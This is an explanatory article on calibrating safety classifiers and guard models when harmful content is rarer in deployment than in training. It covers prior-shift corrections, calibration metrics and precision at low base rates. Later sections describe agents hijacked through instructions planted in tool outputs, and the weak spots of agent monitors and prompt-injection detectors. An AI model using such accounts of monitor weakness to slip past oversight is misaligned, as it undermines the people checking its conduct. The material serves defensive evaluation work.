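# Calibrating safety classifiers when training base rates differ from deployment

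## Base rates, error rates and calibrated scores

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of content, or a record of what someone did with an AI system, is harmful. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts, and AI developers run them on users' prompts and models' replies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the latter two tasks prompt classification and response classification. Most classifiers for AI conversations are themselves language models, known as guard models. Safety classifiers mostly learn from labelled examples, which usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful content than the traffic they are later used on. As a result, their scores tend to overstate the risk, and most of their flags can be wrong.

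Misuse classifiers are designed to detect prohibited uses of an AI system. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one for requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. When it flags a request, the system sends that request to a model with less biological capability. Other misuse classifiers monitor agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in what a tool returns. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that score the record of each finished session so that an analyst can review the suspicious ones.

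What comes out of a classifier is usually a score, a number between 0 and 1 that people often read as the probability that the item is harmful. In a guard model the score comes from the verdict word. The instructions ask for an answer such as "safe" or "unsafe", the model assigns each possible word a number (a logit, higher for likelier words), and the software keeps the logits z of the two verdict words and rescales them:

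score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

This arithmetic guarantees a number between 0 and 1. It does not guarantee that 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful.

The operator then picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. A lower threshold means stricter enforcement. *FlexGuard* (2026), whose guard model scores risk from 0 to 100, suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a boundary so strict that it blocked almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. In the company's tests after it retrained the classifier, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model.

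### A million exchanges

Suppose a classifier screens a million exchanges between users and a chatbot, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each exchange ends up in one of four groups.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

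The base rate is the share of items that are harmful, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 8.3% (900 out of 10,890). The flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, 1.09%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that are flagged, which is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In the example, the false positive rate is 1%, but about 92% of flags are wrong, because the classifier flags 1% of 999,000 harmless exchanges and 90% of only 1,000 harmful ones. An operator who took the flag rate as the share of traffic that is harmful would overestimate that share about elevenfold.

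Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. The classifier in the example scores 98.99%, while a program that never flags anything scores 99.9%. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, had this problem when they audited their data annotators at OpenAI. On a random sample, annotators and auditors agreed nearly all the time because nearly everything was harmless. They switched to auditing, for each category, ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model scored above 0.5.

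Base rates in deployment can be even lower than one in 1,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, half the rate in the example. A footnote compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

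Bayes' rule leads to the same 8.3% without any counting, and it separates what the classifier contributes from what the traffic contributes. It is simplest in odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely a harmful item is to be flagged than a harmless one. In the example it is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds before the flag are 1,000 to 999,000, or about 0.001. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 0.09 after the flag, or a probability of 0.09 / 1.09 = 8.3%. The flag is strong evidence, but most flagged items are still harmless because harmful items are so rare. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999.

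Only the prior odds depend on the traffic. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, the odds before the flag are 1, the odds after it are 90, and the same classifier has a precision of 98.9%. Abbasi and colleagues use the equivalent formula in probabilities, where b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate:

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the items scored 0.2 are harmful. One can check this with a reliability diagram, which groups labelled items into bins by score (for example, 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of harmful items in each bin against the bin's average score. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the scores overstate the risk.

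Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of items in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share harmful − average score|

The weighting can hide large errors when harm is rare. Suppose that in the example all 10,890 flagged exchanges have a score of 0.9, and all the others have a score that matches their true risk of about 0.0001. Each flagged exchange then appears 90% likely to be harmful, when the real chance is 8.3%. Yet flagged exchanges make up so little of the traffic that the ECE is only 0.9%, which would normally be considered excellent.

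Work on guard models usually computes ECE from the model's confidence in its predicted label rather than from its harm score, which can hide the error that a wrong base rate produces. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compare this confidence with how often the label is right. An item scored 0.2 for harm then counts as a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.8 and falls into the same bin as an item scored 0.8. If there are equal numbers of both, with true harm rates of 10% and 70%, every score is ten percentage points too high. But the "safe" verdicts are right 90% of the time and the "unsafe" ones 70%, so average accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence and makes the ECE zero.

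The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and lower is better. It measures both how well a classifier separates harmful items from harmless ones and how well calibrated it is. A Brier score needs to be compared with a baseline, because a very low score is possible without any ability to tell items apart. In the million exchanges, a program that gives every item a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of about 0.001, although it cannot distinguish any item from any other.

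Ranking and calibration are separate properties, so a classifier can rank items well and still be poorly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A classifier that gives every harmless item 0.6 and every harmful item 0.7 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but calibrated scores would be 0 and 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them in a way that preserves the order can move every score away from the true frequency of harm without changing AUROC. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false flags when harmful items are rare.

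Guard models can rank items well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own model, LLaDA-Guard, with other models on held-out benchmarks. Qwen3Guard ranked items best, with an average area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision across all thresholds) of 94.06 out of 100, against 92.66 for LLaDA-Guard. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 0.1384 against 0.0875. Liu and colleagues found a larger calibration error in the guard model WildGuard. On prompts written to break through a model's safeguards, it had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.8%. On ordinary benchmarks, its ECE for prompts ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. Because calibration can vary this much between datasets, calling a classifier calibrated means little without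 saying on what data.

Some miscalibration is easy to repair. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced one guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. A temperature is a constant that divides the log-odds of every score, log(p/(1−p)), so it doesn't change how the items are ranked. The researchers also tested a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Rescaling can't separate items that share a score, and the operator has almost no room to move the threshold. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

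### Why training data contains so much harm

If one item in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 1,000 harmful examples by random sampling requires labeling about a million items. At a minute per item, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Some categories are rarer. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%, so collecting 1,000 examples would require about 2.5 million labels for self-harm and nearly six million for hateful threats.

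A test set of 10,000 exchanges drawn at random from the example would contain about ten harmful ones, too few to tell a recall of 90% from one of 70%. A training set with very little abuse also gives the classifier examples of only a few of the ways people are abusive, and the classifier may overfit to them.

Developers therefore search for harmful examples, and the oldest method is to find posts that contain words from a fixed list. This tends to return a narrow range of content and works badly in languages that lack a good list. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) describes a workaround that starts with a few seed words and looks for candidates near them in a vector space, where texts with similar content lie close together. Other developers sample from communities or users known for abuse. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a contest in detecting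 online sexism, combined several methods because abuse in general may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of content, and sexism is only part of that abuse.

OpenAI's team used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random pool of production traffic, and annotators received a mix of random items, high-scoring items and items scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment with about 2,000 new labels per round, roughly 40% of the items chosen this way were undesired in some category, compared with 3.4% of items drawn at random. The gain was largest for hateful threats, at 22-fold. For categories that were still scarce, the team used a language model to write examples.

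All these methods oversample harmful items, giving them a larger share of the training data than they have in live traffic. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public training sets and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive, while the rate in live traffic is probably below 1%. Test data for newer systems is no closer to live traffic. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that contained both classes.

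Moving a classifier from such data to live traffic changes the base rate. If nothing else changes, this is called prior shift. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also uses the names label shift and target shift. The distribution of content x within each class y, written p(x|y), stays fixed, and only the class shares p(y) differ. Harmful items in live traffic look like those in training, and so do harmless ones, but a much smaller share of the traffic is harmful. Recall and the false positive rate at a given threshold carry over to live traffic, as does AUROC, because none of them depends on the class shares. Precision, the flag rate and calibration depend on those shares, so they do not carry over.

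Oversampling by word list or by score already somewhat weakens this assumption, because the harmful items it finds are not a representative sample of all harmful items. For example, a keyword search misses misspelt abuse.

LLaDA-Guard illustrates how a change in base rate affects scores where the assumption does hold. The model estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a probability of harm by assuming that both classes are equally common, as they were among its 40,000 training examples. A text that is equally probable in both cases gets a score of 0.5. In traffic with one harmful item in 1,000, the same text has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The scores overstate the log-odds of harm by the same amount for every text.

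## How oversampling harmful examples shifts a classifier's scores

For LLaDA-Guard that amount is 6.9, and it depends only on the base rates of the training data and the live traffic. Bayes' rule holds for a single text x just as it does for a flag:

odds that x is harmful = b / (1 − b) × p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio again, this time for a text instead of a flag. Under prior shift the content of each class stays the same, so this ratio also stays the same, and only b changes. Dividing the odds in live traffic by the odds in the training data cancels the ratio:

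live odds / training odds = [b_live / (1 − b_live)] / [b_train / (1 − b_train)]

There is no x on the right. The change of base rate multiplies the odds of every text by the same constant, which on the log-odds scale becomes a constant shift:

shift = log(b_live / (1 − b_live)) − log(b_train / (1 − b_train))

For a classifier trained at a base rate of 50%, the second term is zero. If the live base rate is 0.1%, the first term is log(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.9 (with natural logarithms), so 6.9 has to come off the log-odds of every score. The correction converts the score s to log-odds, adds the shift and converts the result back into a probability p. In one step:

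p = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·q), where r = b_live / b_train and q = (1 − b_live) / (1 − b_train)

### Trained at 50%, used at 0.1%

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the classifier was trained on balanced data but only one item in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, those odds must be divided by 999, which gives 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%. Reading the score as a 90% chance of harm therefore overstates the risk by a factor of about 100. With the same correction, a score of 0.99 becomes 9%, and only a score of 0.999 reaches 50%.

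Milder oversampling produces a smaller shift. The table gives the corrected probability at a live base rate of 0.1% for three training base rates. The middle training rate, 36.7%, is the average share of abusive content that Vidgen and Derczynski found in public training sets.

| Score | Trained at 50% | Trained at 36.7% | Trained at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
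| 0.99 | 9.0% | 14.6% | 47.1% |
| 0.999 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

In the first column, nearly all the differences that matter lie above 0.99. Rounding scores to two decimals erases them. A recorded 0.99 could mean a corrected probability anywhere from 6% to 17%, and a recorded 1.00 could mean anything from 17% to certainty. Working with a guard model's logits avoids this rounding. The log-odds of the score equal the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, so the correction only requires subtracting 6.9 from the "unsafe" logit.

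The shift is the same for every item, so it changes neither their order nor the AUROC. Flagging every item with a corrected probability of at least 10% is the same as flagging every item with a raw score of at least 0.991. An operator who only needs to choose which items to flag can therefore move the threshold instead of correcting the scores. The correction matters when someone uses the score as a probability, for example to compare two harm categories with different training mixes, or to estimate how much harm the traffic contains by adding up scores.

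The formula requires the base rates in both training and deployment. Developers know the training rate, but an operator who uses another company's guard model may not. The deployment rate often has to be estimated.

### Where the formula comes from

Statisticians knew this result long before guard models existed. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, trace it to the 1970s. Epidemiologists usually credit a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke. Econometricians credit Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

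King and Zeng wanted to study wars. Their data had 303,814 entries, each a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of the pairs were at war. They proposed keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the model. Logistic regression computes log-odds as a constant, the intercept, plus a weighted sum of features. Sampling by outcome distorts only the intercept, so the correction subtracts one number from it:

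log[((1 − τ) / τ) × (y / (1 − y))]

Here τ is the share of events in the population, and y is their share in the sample. When τ is 0.1% and y is 50%, the result is again 6.9.

In the same year, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a version for any classifier that outputs probabilities. Elkan noted that the theorem relaxes a basic assumption of machine learning, that training and test data come from the same population. The theorem is about true probabilities, but a classifier's scores are estimates, and any errors in them carry through the formula.

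King and Zeng also warn against selecting examples on content as well as on class, because changing the intercept can't correct for it. For example, a researcher might compare liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people who don't have the disease. The patients differ from the others in more than their cancer, since all of them sought care and found the right specialist. A safety team makes a similar mistake if it takes its harmful examples from hired testers and its harmless ones from ordinary users.

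### What each method does to the odds

Undersampling keeps every harmful item and a random fraction β of the harmless ones. This multiplies the training odds by 1/β, so the correction multiplies them by β:

p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived this form in 2015, and *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) rewrites it as a shift of log β in the log-odds. Suppose a million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and a developer keeps all of those but only 1% of the harmless ones (β = 0.01). That leaves 9,990 harmless exchanges and a training base rate of 9.1%. A score of 0.9 then corrects to a probability of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or 8.3%. If the developer undersampled a random sample of live traffic, the correction requires only β, which the developer chose, and not the live base rate.

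Including each harmful example k times in the training set multiplies the training odds of harm by k, so a score s is corrected to p = s / (s + k(1 − s)). Balancing the million exchanges takes 999 copies of each harmful one. The copies add no new information, and a flexible model may memorise them.

Class weights leave the data alone and change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Suppose a fraction p of the items that look like x are harmful, and the developer multiplies the loss on harmful items by w. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average penalty for giving these items a score s is

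−w·p·log(s) − (1 − p)·log(1 − s)

This loss is lowest when s / (1 − s) = w·p / (1 − p), so the odds are w times too high, just as if the developer had made w copies of each harmful example. Weights can also cancel the shift from oversampling. King and Zeng describe weights of τ/y for events and (1 − τ)/(1 − y) for the rest, where τ is the population's base rate and y is the sample's. These weights give an oversampled data set the population's base rate. For a balanced set and a live rate of 0.1%, they are 0.002 and 1.998. King and Zeng note that weighting works better than the intercept correction when the model has the wrong form, but uses the data slightly less efficiently.

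Synthetic examples add new content to the training data. The standard method for tables of numbers is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), which takes a case from the rare class, finds its nearest neighbours in that class (commonly five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between the original and one of those neighbours. There is no such line between two texts, so developers of safety classifiers ask a language model to write new ones, as OpenAI's team did for its scarcest categories. Both methods change the base rate and may also change p(x | harmful), which must stay fixed for the derivation to work.

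### Why temperature scaling cannot undo the shift

Temperature scaling can't correct this shift, because it divides log-odds by a positive number, while the shift adds a constant to them. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature, although in live traffic it should be 0.001. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, which should become −4.7, but dividing by a positive number can't change the sign.

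Choosing the temperature on live traffic can make the important scores worse. Suppose most exchanges score 0.01, which should be about 0.00001 after the base-rate correction. A temperature of 0.4 produces this value by moving their log-odds from −4.6 to −11.5. But the same temperature raises a score of 0.9 to 0.996, when it should fall to 0.009. The overall ECE could still look very good, because it averages over all items and most of them are harmless.

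Temperature scaling is a useful first step because the formula assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training mix. Suppose a guard model is overconfident and its log-odds are all twice as large as they should be. A score of 0.999 should then be 0.969 even on balanced data. Shifting the corrected log-odds by −6.9 gives a probability of 3%, whereas applying the formula to the raw score would give 50%. The developer can fit the temperature on held-out data with the training base rate, then add the shift.

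Platt scaling, another standard method, fits a logistic regression from the score to the outcome. Its intercept lets it represent a shift, but the original version uses the raw score as input. Phelps and colleagues proved that this version can't correct a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on its undersampled training data, because the log-odds of the outcome are linear in the log-odds of the score, not in the score itself. It does work if the classifier's own errors follow a particular S-shaped curve. They recommend using the log-odds of the score as input or, for classifiers with irregular errors, fitting a smooth curve to those log-odds instead of a line.

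Any such method also needs data with the right base rate. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* lists Platt scaling and isotonic regression among the methods that do not deal with prior shift, while Phelps and colleagues use both to correct for undersampling. The two papers address different situations. Fitting either method on a balanced validation set calibrates the scores for balanced traffic and leaves the whole shift in place, whereas fitting it on labelled live traffic corrects for the shift along with other errors.

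### How closely real classifiers follow the formula

Logistic regression follows it almost exactly. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 clinical scenarios, varying the training set size, the number of predictors and the share of patients with the outcome. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and balanced the training data by undersampling, duplication or SMOTE. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average.

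When 1% of patients had the outcome, the formula predicts an intercept of −4.6 after balancing, and the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower. When 10% had it, the formula predicts −2.2, and the medians were −2.1 or lower. Models trained on the original data had medians between −0.05 and 0.03. Refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the balanced models' medians to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling had left about 50 patients to fit 24 predictors.

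Data from real patients gave a similar result. The researchers used age, tumour size and a third variable to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. In the training set, 19.2% of tumours were malignant, which implies a shift of −1.44. The measured intercepts after balancing ranged from −1.32 to −1.50.

Tree-based models are less predictable. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared methods on five public tables of data, whose ratio of common to rare cases ran from 1.9 to 70. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Liu repeated each test with ten random seeds. These are the averages over all data sets and both models:

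| Training method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Duplication | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Undersampling hurt calibration by far the most, especially on the most imbalanced table, where ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this rise to too little training data. The table has only 34 rare cases, so undersampling left about 50 rows to train on, and a control model trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had a nearly identical ECE of 0.397.

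But the control was balanced too, so it has the same prior shift as the model it was meant to explain. Prior shift alone could produce an error this large. A classifier that learned nothing from balanced data would score every item at about 0.5, and with a true rate of 1.4% its ECE would be about 0.49. Fifty rows are too few to learn much from, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.395 comes from the small training set and how much from prior shift.

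Liu also tried the closed-form correction on gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. Average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one table it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, reduced the average to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the closed-form correction failed because SMOTE changes the content of the rare class, so the shift is no longer a pure prior shift.

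The other results suggest a second explanation: the tree models absorbed very little of the shift, so a formula that removes a full shift would overcorrect. On the most imbalanced table, balancing the data should raise the log-odds by about 4.2, but plain duplication, which adds no new content, raised ECE only from 0.008 to 0.010, and SMOTE raised it to 0.019. Elkan had already argued that changing the class balance has little effect on how decision trees grow. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single class assigns probabilities of zero or one, however many copies of a case the leaf holds. Applying the formula to models trained on plain duplicates would help distinguish the two explanations.

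Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' equation can fail even with random undersampling, the case they designed it for. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) predicted wildfires caused by people in part of Alberta, Canada. Each item was a square of 10 by 10 kilometres on one day, and 0.06% of the training items had a fire. The researchers trained random forests on undersampled data, corrected the scores with the equation and added them up to predict the total number of fires over five years. The largest total was more than 40% above the smallest, depending on how many items without a fire they had kept and how many predictors each split could consider. Neither choice should affect the total.

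One cause was that the correction magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation with β at 0.03, the highest score was 0.984 with one setting of the forest and 0.952 with another. After correction, these scores were 0.649 and 0.373. The average predictions under the two settings had been nearly identical, but after correction the first was 4.9% higher. The other cause was that single decision trees overestimated the rare class, by up to 23% in the simulations. The researchers advise against using the equation on tree-based models and recommend a correction that learns the errors from data.

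Guard models are neural networks, and neither study covers them. In theory, a network with enough capacity that is trained with logarithmic loss outputs the true probabilities for its training mix, so the formula applies. But the large calibration errors that Liu and colleagues found in WildGuard show that an operator can't assume a guard model does this. The only direct way to check is to test the model on a sample of labelled live traffic.

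### Harmful examples written by a language model

SMOTE creates examples by interpolating between real ones, which can break the assumption that the content within each class stays fixed. Text generated by a language model could break it more thoroughly. No study cited here tests this on guard models, so what follows is an inference from the formula.

Suppose 90% of the harmful training examples are machine-written, the rest come from real users, and real users write one kind of harmful text that the language model never produces. That kind's share of the harmful training examples is a tenth of its share of real harmful traffic, so the classifier underestimates its likelihood ratio tenfold. If a text of this kind has a 50% probability of being harmful in live traffic, the classifier scores it 0.990 instead of 0.999, and the closed-form correction turns 0.990 into 9%. For a text that resembles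 the machine-written examples but that real attackers seldom write, the corrected probability is too high, so no single constant can fix both errors.

Recalibrating on real traffic can make the scores right on average, so that 9% of the items with a corrected score of 9% are harmful. But it doesn't change the ranking, so it can't separate a badly underrated attack from other items with the same score. Separating them requires training data with more real examples or more realistic synthetic ones.

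There is some evidence that generated examples can hurt performance as well as calibration. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 on 11 data sets in which the rare class made up 5% to 30% of the examples. TabPFN-2.5 is a network that classifies rows of a table from labelled examples in its input, without further training. Adding generated examples of the rare class lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 0.710 to 0.691. The generator was closely related to the classifier and worked from the same data, so its examples added little new information. A large language model can generate examples of kinds of misuse that are missing from a developer's sample, so its examples could help more.

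### Does oversampling improve ranking?

In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, oversampling did not make classifiers better at separating the two classes, a benefit that could have justified the shift in scores. Balancing the training data never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it, especially when the outcome was rare and the training set was small.

Balancing did improve recall at a threshold of 0.5, which is probably why the practice looks successful. In the ovarian cancer data, models trained on the original data detected about 30% of malignant tumours at that threshold. After balancing, they detected about 70% but produced more false positives. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in its training data, had much the same effect without changing the probabilities. The balanced models' probabilities were so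 inflated that, at thresholds of 0.3 and above, using them to choose patients for treatment was worse than treating nobody.

McDowell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a very different model. Moving the threshold raised balanced accuracy from 0.710 to 0.793, while duplicating rare examples lowered it to 0.621. Undersampling raised it to 0.779 and reduced the computation needed to run the model. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* proves that choosing a threshold from data and balancing the loss both approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the data grows, so with enough data, balancing the loss has no advantage over choosing a threshold by that measure.

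The evidence that rebalancing improves discrimination comes mostly from more flexible models and limited data. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, and class weights raised it to 0.861 with hardly any loss of calibration. The gain from SMOTE disappeared once Liu recalibrated the scores, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, describes mixed results in earlier work, with better apparent discrimination for some algorithms but often poor calibration.

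Balancing is standard practice in image recognition, where some classes have far fewer pictures than others. One popular method adds the logarithm of each class's training count to its logit during training, which works much like training on balanced data but doesn't discard any examples. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalised Balanced Softmax* that the full adjustment prescribed by theory did not give the best average recall on most of their data sets. They also note that resampling makes the training data less diverse, which hurts what the network learns about images in general.

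Most of these experiments rebalanced data that the researchers already had. Safety teams more often collect new harmful examples, which adds information and makes the case for oversampling much stronger. King and Zeng show that in logistic regression a rare event usually provides more information than a non-event. With very few events, the model also tends to underestimate their probability. In a simplified case, the error in the intercept is roughly −0.5 divided by the number of events, so it is noticeable with one or two harmful examples and negligible with 1,000. If each label costs the same, a team that can label 10,000 items learns far more from a set with several thousand harmful ones than from a random sample with ten. The team knows the size of the resulting shift and can correct it later.

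How many harmless items to keep is a separate decision. King and Zeng advise collecting as many nonevents (here, harmless items) as possible if they cost nothing, but expect little benefit from more than two to five per event if they are expensive. That advice suits a regression with a few variables better than a safety classifier, which has to keep its false positive rate very low on highly varied traffic. A small sample can miss whole kinds of hard negatives, which are harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as a novelist's questions about poisons. If one kind makes up one in 10,000 harmless exchanges, the million exchanges contain about 100 examples of it, but a random sample of 5,000 harmless exchanges, five for each harmful one, would more likely than not contain none.

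## How many flags are correct when harm is rare

Long before guard models existed, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate makes most alerts false. Suppose one log record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. A detector that flags all of those records, but also flags one harmless record in 1,000, raises about 50 false alarms for each correct one.

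Precision is b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f), where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Better recall can't fix low precision here because recall can't go above 100%. In the million exchanges with 1,000 harmful ones, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts precision to 47%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate times recall, which is 0.09% here.

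When half of the test set is harmful, the base rate (b) is 50% and the formula reduces to r / (r + f). The same tenfold cut in the false positive rate then raises precision only from 98.9% to 99.9%, so the two classifiers look almost equally good on the test set. In live traffic, the classifier with the higher false positive rate raises about 11 false flags for each correct one, while the other raises about one.

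### Rare attacks on AI agents

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect for detectors of hijacked agents. None of the eleven evaluations they audited had varied the share of attacks. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions involving email, banking, web, coding and medical tools. They set each threshold so that it caught 80% of the attacks in the training data, and measured recall and the false positive rate on 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions. They then used the formula to calculate precision at lower attack rates.

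One detector was a logistic regression that used counts of the tools an agent had called and ten features of its behaviour, such as the length of the tools' outputs. Its AUROC was 0.879, which many evaluators would present as a good result. The researchers had no live traffic in which to count attacks, so they assumed an attack rate of 2%. At that rate, the detector would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be real attacks, a precision of 7.6%. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would be 0.4%. A neural network that read the tool calls in order had a higher AUROC, 0.936, and a precision of 23.8% at a 2% attack rate, but it caught only 68% of the test attacks instead of the intended 80%.

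AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. At a 2% attack rate, 7.3% of the flags from its standard decision rule would be correct when it runs on Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure would be 5.4% on AgentDrift but 32% on recorded agent runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, where the monitor flagged far fewer harmless sessions.

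### Which harmless items are in the test

Precision also depends on which harmless items a test contains. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of the harmless test sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless items in the test.

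*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found the same two effects in prompt-injection detectors, which screen text for instructions meant to override an AI system's own. The best detector was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classification. On a test set with 53% injections, it had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Its precision would be 89.3% with 9 harmless prompts per injection, 43.1% with 99, and 7.0% with 999.

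The 1.2% false positive rate applies to everyday requests. Shire and Kim also collected 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about how system prompts work, and the same detector flagged 38% of them. It flagged 31% of the 872 that came from public collections. If such prompts made up 5% of harmless traffic, which is plausible for a tool used by software developers, the overall false positive rate would more than double. With 99 harmless requests for every attack, precision would then fall from 43% to about 25%.

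Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because about a third of these harmless prompts scored above 0.9. Temperature scaling halved the detector's ECE, from 1.1% to 0.5%, but the detector still flagged 38% of the prompts at a threshold of 0.5. Shire and Kim then added 419 hand-written hard negatives to the training data. The false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the hand-written part of the test set, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. A team that writes both its extra training examples and its test examples could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it had solved the problem.

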